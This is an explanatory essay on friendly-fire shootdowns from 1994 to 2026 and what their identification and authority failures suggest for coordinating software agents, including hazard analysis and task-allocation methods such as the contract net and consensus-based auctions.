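The airspace control order barred all coalition aircraft from the no-fly zone until fighters had searched it. The F-15s were first on that day's schedule, so their pilots had good reason to think that no friendly aircraft was ahead of them. But the task force had exempted Army helicopters from this rule for flights inside the security zone, without telling the F-15 pilots. The Army asked to fly beyond the security zone to Irbil without AWACS coverage, and the task force refused. The helicopter pilots then reported to the AWACS and believed this met the coverage requirement.

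The schedules might have revealed the exception, but the air component fixed its flights well in advance, while Army crews rarely knew exactly where they would fly until they reached Zakhu. The air tasking order gave the Black Hawks' times "as required", and the flowsheet that the fighter pilots carried on their knees did not list the helicopters. Each evening the Army sent a report on the next day's flights to a joint operations and intelligence centre at Incirlik, but there was no procedure for passing it on to the air component. The Irbil flight was carrying senior officers, and the task force's commanding general had approved it in writing the day before, but his approval went back to the Army and not to the people who scheduled the fighters.

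The staff of an F-16 squadron across the street from the F-15s collected the helicopter times because the squadron's pilots often flew low and wanted to avoid collisions. The task force commander flew with that squadron, saw the times in its briefings and wrongly assumed that every squadron received them. He had also ridden in the Black Hawks dozens of times, and had come away with the mistaken belief that the AWACS was following them. The last staff officer who seems to have actively coordinated helicopter flights with the air component had left in January, and the job had lapsed.

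### Each pilot relied on the other

After his pass the lead pilot, a captain, asked his wingman to confirm the identification. The wingman was a lieutenant colonel who commanded the squadron, but in the air he took the captain's orders. He answered "Tally two", which the captain took as confirmation, but the wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters. He told investigators, "I did not identify them as friendly; I did not identify them as hostile." He had expected to see Hinds because his leader had called them Hinds, so the second look, which was supposed to be an independent check, added almost nothing to the first. Six months later, however, at a hearing on whether to court-martial him, he testified that he could identify them as Hinds.

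The pilots also disagreed about the order of their radio calls. The captain said he heard the wingman call "Tally two" before announcing the attack to the AWACS. The wingman said the announcement came first, which made his confirmation unnecessary. The Board accepted the captain's version. A military judge who investigated the charges against the wingman found the wingman's version more likely and recommended dismissing the charges.

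Meanwhile, the command officer heard the lead pilot's reports and waited for the pilots to ask him for guidance, but they never did. He testified that he took the call "engaged" to mean they were going down for a closer look. Leveson, Allen and Storey point out in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the rules of engagement gave him the decision to engage, but that some pilots believed it was theirs if a threat was imminent.

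This overlap had already become apparent a week earlier, when F-15 pilots preparing to attack an Iraqi aircraft at first ignored another command officer who told them to stop. At a meeting afterward, the air component's director of operations told the F-15 detachment's representative that the command officer's word was final. GAO could not establish whether the wingman had attended.

### Competing explanations

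The Board described a chain of events that began when the task force failed to give its components clear guidance and ended when the captain misidentified the helicopters and the wingman failed to say that he had not identified them. The Board nevertheless held that the captain had fired within the rules of engagement.

GAO judged the Board's investigation extensive but found three faults in its report. The Board omitted the pilots' duty to report to the command officer, repeated a former commander's mistaken testimony that this officer had no decision-making authority, and drew the wrong conclusion about the identification code. GAO also added evidence about motive. Officials described poor discipline among the F-15 pilots and an intense rivalry with the F-16 pilots, two of whom were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later.

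The strongest evidence against the pilots is that they had no need to hurry. The mission director told GAO that the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the zone. GAO is more cautious about whether calling the command officer would have helped, and he believed the Black Hawks were on the ground elsewhere. But he usually had the AWACS crew identify unknown aircraft. The AWACS had been receiving steady friendly replies for part of the intercept, so someone might have noticed them with a few more minutes.

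In *Fratricide*, Owskey (1996), an Air Force officer writing at the Army War College, puts more weight on discipline. He argues that the operation had the correct doctrine, properly approved rules and the best technology available, and he attributes fratricide to undisciplined aggressiveness, which commanders have a duty to control. This may explain the haste, but not why the Army and the Air Force had different versions of the same order, which discipline in the cockpit would not have corrected.

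Scott Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) attributes the actions of the trained and experienced people involved to practical drift, in which local routines slowly move away from the written rules because the routines suit the daily work better. These routines do no harm while the groups that follow them rarely interact, but they become dangerous when the groups suddenly depend on each other, because each expects the others to be following the written rules. The missing handover fits this description well.

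Leveson agrees with Snook that practice moved away from procedure, but disputes some of his details. Snook gives weight to a broken radar console, which had forced the enroute controller to sit apart from the zone controller. Leveson replies that the enroute controller would not have handed the helicopters over from his usual seat either, and could not have told his colleague where they were. Snook also stresses that the crew had never trained as a team. Leveson thinks it more plausible that their superiors had never assigned the job, since experienced controllers and instructors were confused about it too.

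She herself explains the shootdown as a failure of control. Anyone who controls a process needs an accurate picture of it, and feedback to keep that picture accurate. In northern Iraq, parts of the organisation changed at different times without the others adjusting, which she calls asynchronous evolution. This covers cases that practical drift does not, such as the second identification code and the helicopters' radio frequency, which staff officers decided on without telling everyone affected.

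Leveson and colleagues say they aim to understand the accident rather than assign blame, but Leveson criticizes the captain more harshly than the Board did. She lists several apparent breaches of the rules of engagement, including his failure to establish hostile intent, and concludes that the situation was not an emergency. The rules are secret, so outsiders cannot settle whether he broke them. The testimony is also unreliable, because the witnesses faced possible prosecution and the pilots' accounts changed over time.

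The Air Force investigated 14 officers and court-martialled one, the AWACS senior director, for dereliction of duty. The court acquitted him. The Air Force dropped its charges against the wingman, which included negligent homicide. Both pilots received letters of reprimand, and the Air Force's chief of staff later disqualified them from aviation service for three years.

Many of the corrections were organisational. The task force added helicopter flight times to the air tasking order and required AWACS control for every flight in the zone. AWACS controllers had to periodically broadcast the helicopters' positions to all aircraft.

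### Hazard analysis for several controllers

Leveson and her students have developed a method for finding such flaws before an accident, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that the method covers accidents in which components interact unsafely although none has failed. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2020) describes four steps. Analysts first define the purpose of the analysis, then model the control structure to show who directs whom. Next, they identify unsafe control actions, in which a controller omits a necessary action, takes a harmful one, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or too late. Finally, they work out how each unsafe action could occur and lead to a loss.

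Analyzing one controller at a time can miss a dangerous combination. If the enroute controller doesn't tell the fighters about the helicopters, the omission is harmless if the zone controller tells them, but dangerous if neither does. Johnson (2017), in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, argued that safety depends partly on coordination whenever decision-makers depend on one another, and that existing methods gave analysts little guidance on coordination. He extended Leveson's accident model to cover it.

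Kopeikin's 2024 *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* added a procedure for finding unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers. It checks for gaps and overlaps in authority, faulty transfers, and mismatches. Two controllers that can each take or not take three actions produce 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and five produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768, before counting the order of the actions. Kopeikin's algorithm uses more abstract descriptions to keep the number manageable, and software can automate part of the analysis.

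He applied the method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found possible causes of accidents that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one case study, and finding more possible causes does not by itself show that the method prevents accidents.

### Two agents sharing a database

The same approach works for software agents. Suppose a billing agent and a storage agent share the customer database behind the payment page. The billing agent records payments and can restore the database from a backup if it finds errors. The storage agent deletes the records of closed accounts to free space. Either can make a backup. The company wants to avoid interrupting payments or losing records it still needs. Pairing what one agent does or fails to do with what the other does gives unsafe combinations such as these.

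| Billing agent | Storage agent | Result | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no backup, expecting the storage agent to | Makes no backup, expecting the billing agent to, and deletes records | The only copy is gone | Gap |
| Waits for free space before it records more payments | Waits for the billing agent's approval before it deletes anything | Payments stop | Gap |
| Starts a backup | Deletes records before the backup finishes | The backup is incomplete | Overlap |
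| Restores last night's backup | Deletes records during the restoration | Some deleted records come back | Overlap |
| Stops making backups because the storage agent is taking over the job | Has not yet received the job | Nobody makes backups in the meantime | Transfer |
| Notices a mistaken deletion but lacks permission to stop it | Continues, since it has received no objection | More records disappear | Mismatch |

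The analyst then asks how each combination could come about. In the first row, both agents' instructions may require only that a backup exist, and each agent may assume from an unfinished job in the log that the other is making one. The company could make the storage agent responsible for backups and set the database to block any deletion until a complete backup contains the records to be deleted. That check would prevent the losses in the first and third rows, whatever the agents believed. For the last row, the company would need to change permissions so that the billing agent can pause a deletion.

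The analysis is reliable only if it starts from an accurate picture of the control structure. An analyst who relied on the Air Force's written orders in early 1994 would have wrongly assumed that controllers handed helicopters over at the border, that both services received the same tasking order, and that no friendly aircraft entered the zone before the fighters. A company can check its own picture by comparing the agents' written assignments with logs of what they did. It might find that the billing agent has made every backup for months, although the job belongs to the storage agent. Backups would then stop if somebody switched the billing agent off.

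## Friendly fire by air defences and fighters, 2003 to 2026

A missile crew may have only about a minute to decide whether an approaching object is an enemy, which is seldom long enough to ask headquarters and get a reply. Armed forces therefore decide in advance who may fire at an aircraft or missile, and under what conditions. Even so, several crews have shot down aircraft from their own side since 2003. In the two best-documented cases, nobody disputed the crew's right to fire at the target it believed it had identified.

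### The right to engage

Engagement authority is the right to authorise a weapon to fire at a particular target. In US practice, the joint force commander holds it and can delegate it as far down as a single ship or battery. Identification authority is the right to label a track, the radar record of one moving object, as friendly, hostile or unknown. Different people can hold the two rights. For example, a control centre with several radars may label the track, while a battery with access only to its own radar fires.

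The weapons control status sets how sure crews must be of a target's identity before they fire. Under "weapons free" they may fire at anything they have not positively identified as friendly, including aircraft that nobody can identify. Under "weapons tight" they may fire only at targets they have positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

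Commanders also divide the sky into engagement zones, which work much like the boundaries between ground units. Fighters normally deal with intruders in a fighter engagement zone, and surface-to-air missiles in a missile engagement zone. In a joint engagement zone both may fire, so safety there depends on telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

Crews do this partly with identification friend or foe (IFF), the coded query and automatic reply that F-15 pilots tried over northern Iraq in 1994. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder also fails to reply. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989), aircraft had for years been responsible for proving they were friendly, and a crew would almost certainly treat one that failed to do so as hostile.

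None of these controls removes the right of self-defence. A crew that is under attack, or sees that an attack is about to begin, may fire under any status and in any zone without asking anyone. Commanders could hardly withdraw this right, since an enemy missile might arrive before they could give permission to fire. But it makes the crew's authority depend on its own identification of the target. Suppose a friendly aircraft flies towards a battery that is under weapons hold, so the crew may not fire. If the battery's computer then labels the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery, the crew may fire at once, and the officers who should have made the decision may not hear of it until afterwards.

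### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within two weeks. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes the batteries' job as shooting down short-range ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions.

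The first was a British Tornado, returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. An IFF query brought no reply. The battery's crew fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died.

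The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were much too broad. They covered missiles from all over the world instead of just the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent met them. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

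Coalition aircraft used two IFF modes, one encrypted and one not, so the crew should have had two ways to recognise the Tornado. The encrypted mode failed because of a fault in the aircraft, most likely in its power supply. The battery could not use the unencrypted mode because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this isolation might explain the missing codes. It also thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the aircraft with a wider view of the airspace. The late equipment may therefore have deprived the crew of both the unencrypted mode and that wider view. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), a thesis supervised by Leveson, concludes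 that the battery relied on a single source of identification, which failed.

The airmen did not know that their aircraft was not answering IFF queries. The navigator had checked the IFF switches, but some power failures did not trigger a cockpit warning. The encrypted mode had passed a ground test, yet the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any query during the mission. There was a procedure for flying home with a broken IFF, but a crew could follow it only if they knew about the fault. The airmen flew back at the published speeds and heights, which planners had set without considering where the Patriot batteries were.

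American investigators put more weight on the aircraft. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), from the US military's media service DVIDS, they attributed the misidentification to its transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but it listed those rules among the causes because they did not stop a crew from firing at a misidentified friendly aircraft. The British reading is more useful for prevention because transponders will sometimes fail, and the rules need to protect friendly aircraft when that happens.

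The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18C, which a Patriot shot down on 2 April. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* placed the loss near Karbala and identified the pilot killed as Lieutenant Nathan White. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation later blamed operators at two Patriot batteries. Both batteries had mistaken the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, and soldiers had violated launch procedures. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigation's public summary did not explain either finding.

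The Defense Science Board's account implies that the computers mistook White's aircraft for a ballistic missile. If so, the crews believed they were doing their main job and were not firing in self-defence. The agreement between two batteries was weak evidence of a missile if they ran the same software or shared the same track, though it may have reassured the crews.

The Board also pointed to the large number of friendly aircraft. In 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, while the Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. At one mistake in 1,000 sorties, it would raise 41 false alarms, more than four-fifths of the total. Yet in an exercise with 100 missiles and 100 friendly aircraft, even software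 with the higher error rate would usually raise no false alarms. After such training, a crew could have good reason to trust the system, but that trust would be misplaced in the war.

Other weaknesses were well known before the invasion. Encrypted IFF had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships also could not reliably combine their tracks. A US aircraft also fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

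The Board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. This would slow the response to a heavy missile attack, which the largely automatic protocol was designed for, and would help only if operators had information from outside the battery. A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado, but the symbol on the screen and the missing IFF reply both came from the battery's own equipment.

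### USS Gettysburg, 22 December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two Navy F/A-18F jets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles from the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that was attacking the carrier's strike group that night. The first jet's two crew members ejected before the missile destroyed it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. The cruiser's crew also tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

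The Navy released its investigation in December 2025 with many passages blacked out. The details here come from press accounts that quote it, mainly The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* and Air Force Times. None describes a dispute over who could order the shots. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence, its captain decided to fire, and the admiral commanding the group could have overruled him.

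But the captain did not have an accurate picture of which aircraft were flying. His ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days earlier. It took no part in planning that day's strikes on Yemen. The air wing circulated its air defence brief to only some of the units involved, and without full approval from the group's air and missile defence commander. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the group reassigned strike jets to hunt drones and missiles. The captain told investigators that this surprised him, and he called his superiors to voice concern. Later, as the jets came back, observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

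The equipment that should have corrected this belief was unreliable. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF equipment had broken down repeatedly and sometimes displayed old data, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the group's radar aircraft had a radar problem. The two jets appeared on the cruiser's system as "unknown".

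According to Air Force Times, the strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice something wrong, when friendly tracks appeared where the display had shown a missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order after five minutes would have come too late for either jet. Task & Purpose reports that investigators thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

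The investigators blamed the captain's decision but also found that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent it, but did not provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for insisting on a correction when a colleague is making a mistake. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) likewise lists weak backup, too little joint training and a lack of cohesion, and does not mention equipment. However, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF fault affected many ships, and another put the cost of correcting the fleet's air defence system at more than $55 million.

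The equipment and human failures were connected. People elsewhere in the group had the information that would have saved the jet, but the systems that should have sent it to the cruiser were failing, so someone needed to pass it on by voice. The cruiser's crew had little reason to ask for it if they thought IFF was working. More joint training might have taught them to ask anyway, but it would not have told them that their display was out of date.

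### The losses of 2026

Much less is known about two later incidents. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) states that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. This happened late on 1 March US Eastern time (the morning of 2 March in Kuwait). All six crew members ejected safely. Kuwait acknowledged the incident, and Central Command said the cause was under investigation.

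Press reports give a more specific version that officials had not confirmed. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites unnamed sources who say that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have fired three missiles at the jets while responding to drones. If this is correct, a misreading of the situation in one cockpit led to the loss of three aircraft. It would also make the case more like the 1994 shootdown than the Patriot ones, with the added difficulty that the shooter and the targets belonged to different countries.

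On 4 December 2026 a US F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after Iranian drone and missile launches in the area. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary assessment that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the pilot was in good condition, a full investigation was under way and it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. "Incorrect targeting" could mean that the other pilot misidentified the F-16, or that a weapon aimed at a drone went to the wrong target.

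### Faults of identification and faults of authority

An identification fault is a wrong belief about what something is or who is operating it. An authority fault is a missing, disputed or ignored rule about who may act. The earlier cases involve both, in different proportions.

| Aircraft | What the shooter took it for | Fault of identification | Fault of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Anti-radiation missile | Broad criteria; faulty transponder; missing codes | Self-defence rules that relied on the computer's label |
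| F/A-18C, 2003 | Ballistic missile | The same mistake at two batteries | Soldiers broke launch procedures |
| Two F/A-18Fs, 2024 | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Failing IFF and data link; a belief that all friendly jets had landed | A defence brief without full approval; nobody used the power to stop the firing |

A clearer rule about who decided whether to fire could have helped in 1994, but it would not have saved the Tornado. The Patriot battery already had no role against aircraft, and its crew would have agreed that they should not fire at one.

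The self-defence rule is harder to classify because it links the two kinds of fault. It gave the crew authority to fire on anything the computer labelled as an attacking missile, so a wrong label also gave them authority they should not have had. Narrower criteria would have reduced labelling errors. Requiring a second source of identification before the crew could fire would have limited the damage from misplaced authority, but it would have caused some delay when the missile was real.

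### Encounters that nobody counts

Investigators study the encounters that end in a loss, so these cases show how mistakes happen but not how often the same conditions cause no harm. The Defense Science Board is unusual in reporting the total number of sorties, which was 41,000. Two aircraft were lost, or about one in 20,000 sorties. The Board estimated that about 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation was much lower. Nobody has published how many of those aircraft had a silent transponder, or how many crews were cut off from their headquarters and correctly held their fire.

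Without such figures it is hard to rank the causes. The Gettysburg's IFF equipment failed several times during the deployment, apparently without any earlier shots at friendly jets. This pattern suggests that the IFF fault became dangerous in combination with something else, such as the belief that every aircraft had landed, but the pattern does not show which correction would prevent the most accidents. Near misses rarely become public either. Task & Purpose points out that the military's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned only the jet it had shot down, and the investigation later revealed the other two.

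Quick firing also has benefits that are easy to overlook. In 2003 the Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Air Force Times cites more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack Navy forces by late 2024. A rule that made crews wait longer before firing might have saved the Tornado but led to the loss of a ship.

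A company that runs software agents can collect better data by logging each time one agent flags another as a threat, even if the first agent then takes no action. If the security agent has flagged the deployment agent 300 times in a month and isolated it once, the other 299 records show which checks prevented a mistake. But the company has to decide to keep these records, because an agent that takes no action often leaves none.

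### What agents would need to know about one another

None of these cases involved AI agents, so they can only suggest where problems might arise. The main lesson is that assigning authority clearly does not prevent harm from an agent that is mistaken about who else is acting. Suppose a company gives its security agent the sole right to disconnect machines. The agent must ask a machine's owner first unless it is itself under attack. The deployment agent begins a release and sends test requests to every service, including the security agent's own. The deployment agent's credential has expired, so the requests lack a valid signature. The security agent classifies them as an attack and disconnects the deployment agent's machine halfway through the release. This happens even though the security agent followed its instructions and no other agent claimed the right to disconnect machines.

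The company could start with the emergency exception. The British inquiry wanted the Patriot's criteria to match the missiles that Iraq was known to have. Similarly, the exception could list specific signs of attack, such as an attempt to change the security agent's permissions, and exclude unfamiliar traffic.

The agents would also need shared state, a common record of which agents are active, what each is working on and until when. The record has to include late changes, like the reassignment of the strike jets, and show when it was last updated. An empty list might mean that nobody is working or that the updates have stopped, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the second for the first. If each agent reports every ten seconds, a minute of silence should change its entry to "unknown", which should never be treated as "absent".

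Identity signals, such as digital signatures that other agents can check, would tie each action to the agent that took it. If a check fails, the checking agent should try a different route. In the example, the security agent could look up the release in the shared record or query the deployment agent directly. The second route adds little if it depends on the same server as the first. The Patriot crew may have had this problem, because its alternatives may both have depended on the missing communications equipment. A valid signature does not prove which agent acted, since an intruder can steal a credential.

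The agent that sends the signal needs to check whether others can read it. After the Tornado inquiry, the head of the Royal Air Force's Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure. The deployment agent could run a similar check at the start of each release by asking the security agent to confirm that it recognises the deployment agent's signature. The deployment agent would then find the expired credential before sending any test requests.

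Time to object means a pause between announcing an action and taking it. The pause must be long enough for the others to notice and reply, but too short for a real attack to do serious damage. Another agent might answer within a second, but a person woken at night might need ten minutes. If the attack could do its damage in two minutes, the company can let other agents object beforehand and give the person a way to reverse the action afterwards. McCarthy similarly says that missile systems must let operators terminate an engagement after launch. The need for reversible actions favours having the security agent block new connections to a machine rather than wipe it.

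A pause is useless if nobody has the job of responding to objections. In the Red Sea the objection was short and clear, yet no order followed for almost five minutes. When the affected agent objects, software can automatically suspend the action until a supervisor decides. An intruder who controlled the deployment agent would also object, so the company could let an objection stop the security agent from disconnecting the machine but keep the limits on new connections in place.

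## Deciding which agent gets which task

A shared record and a pause for objections help agents that already have tasks, but the tasks must first be assigned, ideally with exactly one owner each. A central assigner can hand them out, agents can bid for them, or each agent can choose its own.

### Central assignment

The military version of central assignment is the weapon-target assignment problem, which asks which weapon should fire at which target. Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, set out to minimise the expected value of the targets that survive, plus the cost of the weapons used. Leaving out the cost, the quantity to minimise is

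∑ⱼ wⱼ ∏ᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the value of target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys it. The decision variable xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i fires at target j and 0 otherwise. Each weapon can go to at most one target. The product is the probability that every weapon fired at target j misses, if the misses are independent.

Suppose a ship has three interceptors and two missiles are approaching. Missile A would do 100 units of damage and missile B would do 60.

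| Interceptor | Chance of destroying A | Chance of destroying B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 80% |
| Y | 80% | 20% |
| Z | 50% | 50% |

A simple method, maximum marginal return, repeatedly makes whichever single assignment prevents the most damage. It sends interceptor X at A, then Z at B, then Y at A. The expected damage is 100 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 from A and 60 × 0.5 = 30 from B, or 32 in total. Sending X at B and the other two at A would reduce this to 100 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 from A and 60 × 0.2 = 12 from B, or 22 in total. The simple method does worse because it uses X on A, although X is the only interceptor that works well against B.

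There are only eight ways to assign all three interceptors here, so a computer can check them all. With twenty interceptors and ten missiles there are 10²⁰ ways, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. Better exact methods skip most of the possibilities, but Mammadov and colleagues point out that the running time of these methods still grows exponentially. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an exact method that stays fast on every large case. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) classes it as a nonlinear integer programme. It is an integer programme because weapons come in whole numbers, and it is nonlinear because the value of a second interceptor depends on where the first one went.

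Much software work avoids this difficulty. If each task needs only one agent, and its value does not depend on which agents do the other tasks, a computer can quickly find the best assignment, even for thousands of tasks.

Mammadov and colleagues object to central assignment for two other reasons: no tasks get assigned if the central computer fails, and every unit has to spend time and bandwidth reporting what it sees. Agents on one company network can report using much less time and bandwidth, but the assigner still needs to know what each agent can do and whether it is busy. It also needs a correct list of targets, because even a perfect assigner could have sent a missile at each returning jet if it had relied on the Gettysburg's mistaken picture of the sky.

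### The contract net

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes how computers in a network can negotiate over who does what. A computer with a task becomes its manager and announces it to the others. The announcement contains the conditions a bidder must meet, a short description of the task, the information each bid should include and a deadline for bids. Idle computers rank the announcements they have received and bid on one. The manager awards the contract as soon as a bid is good enough, or picks the best bid at the deadline. The winner, called the contractor, reports the result to the manager. It can also split the task into parts and become the manager of those parts.

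Smith simulated a network that maps vehicle traffic. Some computers had processing power but no sensors, so they acted as managers and announced a sensing task. Each sensor gave priority to the nearest manager, while each manager selected a mix of sensors spread across its area. Both sides had a choice, so the negotiation could account for both criteria without any computer needing information about the whole network.

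Bids are binding, and a computer may have several outstanding, so it can win several contracts at once. It then works through them in the order they arrived, so an urgent task may wait behind a trivial one. Smith considered letting winners refuse, but this would have required at least one extra message per contract. He called these choices tentative. For software agents today, knowing that the winner can start is usually worth one more message.

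If no computer bids, the manager announces the task again. If there is still no bid, it can require each computer to reply immediately that it is busy, is ineligible or ranks other tasks higher. The manager can then wait for busy computers, loosen conditions that no computer meets, or do the work itself. It can also detect that a contractor has failed and announce the task again.

The manager therefore stays responsible for the task no matter which agent carries it out. But if the manager fails before awarding the task, no agent is left to announce it again. Two managers can also announce the same work. If the deployment agent and the security agent both notice that the payment server is down, each may award a contract to restart it.

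### The consensus-based bundle algorithm

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes an auction with no manager. Its consensus-based bundle algorithm, designed for fleets of autonomous vehicles, lets agents compare bids directly. Each agent records the highest bid it knows of for every task and who made it. It also keeps a bundle, the set of tasks it intends to do.

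1. Each agent adds tasks to its bundle one at a time. It picks the task that would add the most value, and bids that added value, but only if this beats the highest bid on its list.
2. Neighbouring agents exchange lists. For each task the higher bid replaces the lower, and a fixed rule breaks ties.
3. An agent that has lost a task drops it, together with every task it added afterwards. It had calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would also be doing the lost task.
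4. The agents repeat these steps until nothing changes.

Suppose three drones have to inspect a bridge, a dam and a substation after a flood. The table gives the value of each inspection as a drone's first job. An inspection done as a second job is worth half its listed value because the results arrive later. No drone may take more than two jobs.

| Drone | Bridge | Dam | Substation |
|---|---|---|---|
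| A | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 2 | 7 | 5 |

In the first round, drone A bids 10 for the bridge and 3 for the dam. Drone B bids 9 for the bridge and 4 for the substation, and drone C bids 7 for the dam and 2.5 for the substation. When they exchange lists, A wins the bridge and C wins the dam. B bid the most for the substation but has to drop it, because B had added it to its list after the bridge, which it lost.

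In the second round the substation is B's first job, so B bids 8 for it. B cannot beat the bids of 10 for the bridge and 7 for the dam. A and C take no second job, because the substation would then be worth only 1 to A and 2.5 to C, less than B's old bid of 4. The drones exchange lists again and find no conflicts. A has the bridge, B the substation and C the dam, for a total of 25, the best possible result in this example.

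The algorithm guarantees an assignment worth at least half as much as the best one. It can fall well short of the best because each agent takes the most valuable task it can win. Suppose two drones can take one job each. The first values the bridge at 10 and the dam at 9, and the second values the bridge at 9 and the dam at 0. The first drone takes the bridge and leaves the second with the dam, for a total of 10. Swapping the jobs would give 18. Results are usually much closer to the best than this.

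The guarantee depends on diminishing returns: a task must never become more valuable to an agent because of the other tasks it has taken on. This condition fails if, for example, a drone that is already at the dam for one task can inspect the spillway with almost no extra effort. Its bid for the spillway then rises as its bundle grows, and the agents may keep outbidding one another without settling. *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations* (2026) adjusted the bids of satellites whose scores did not always diminish, so that the satellites could still agree.

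Bids also have to reach every agent, directly or through others. On a poor radio link, they may arrive after the situation has changed. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) therefore uses release messages that clear only the claim they refer to, so an old message cannot erase a stronger claim by another robot. Finally, the agents need to value tasks using the same information. *Energy-Aware Distributed Task Allocation via Local Submodular Maximization* (2026) shows, for a related algorithm, that agents who do not know what others have taken on can overestimate how much their own work would add. This leaves the assignment valid but lowers its guaranteed value.

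The standard algorithm gives each task to one agent, which does not suit a target that needs two interceptors. Mammadov and colleagues let several agents join the same target, each bidding how much its weapon would reduce the expected damage. In their simulations, this gave better assignments than older methods and used less communication.

A drone can calculate its bid from its distance to the dam, but an agent built on a language model has to estimate how well it would do the job. Tomašev and colleagues warn that current models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong. An agent that overrates itself will win tasks that should have gone to other agents, so a company would do better to base bids on each agent's past results.

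### Cursor's experiments with self-selection

Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, let agents choose their own tasks while building a web browser from scratch. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports that the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was meant to let only one agent change the file at a time. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Some held it too long or forgot to release it. Others crashed while holding it, tried to take a lock they already had, or changed the file without one. More prompting did not help, according to Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases*.

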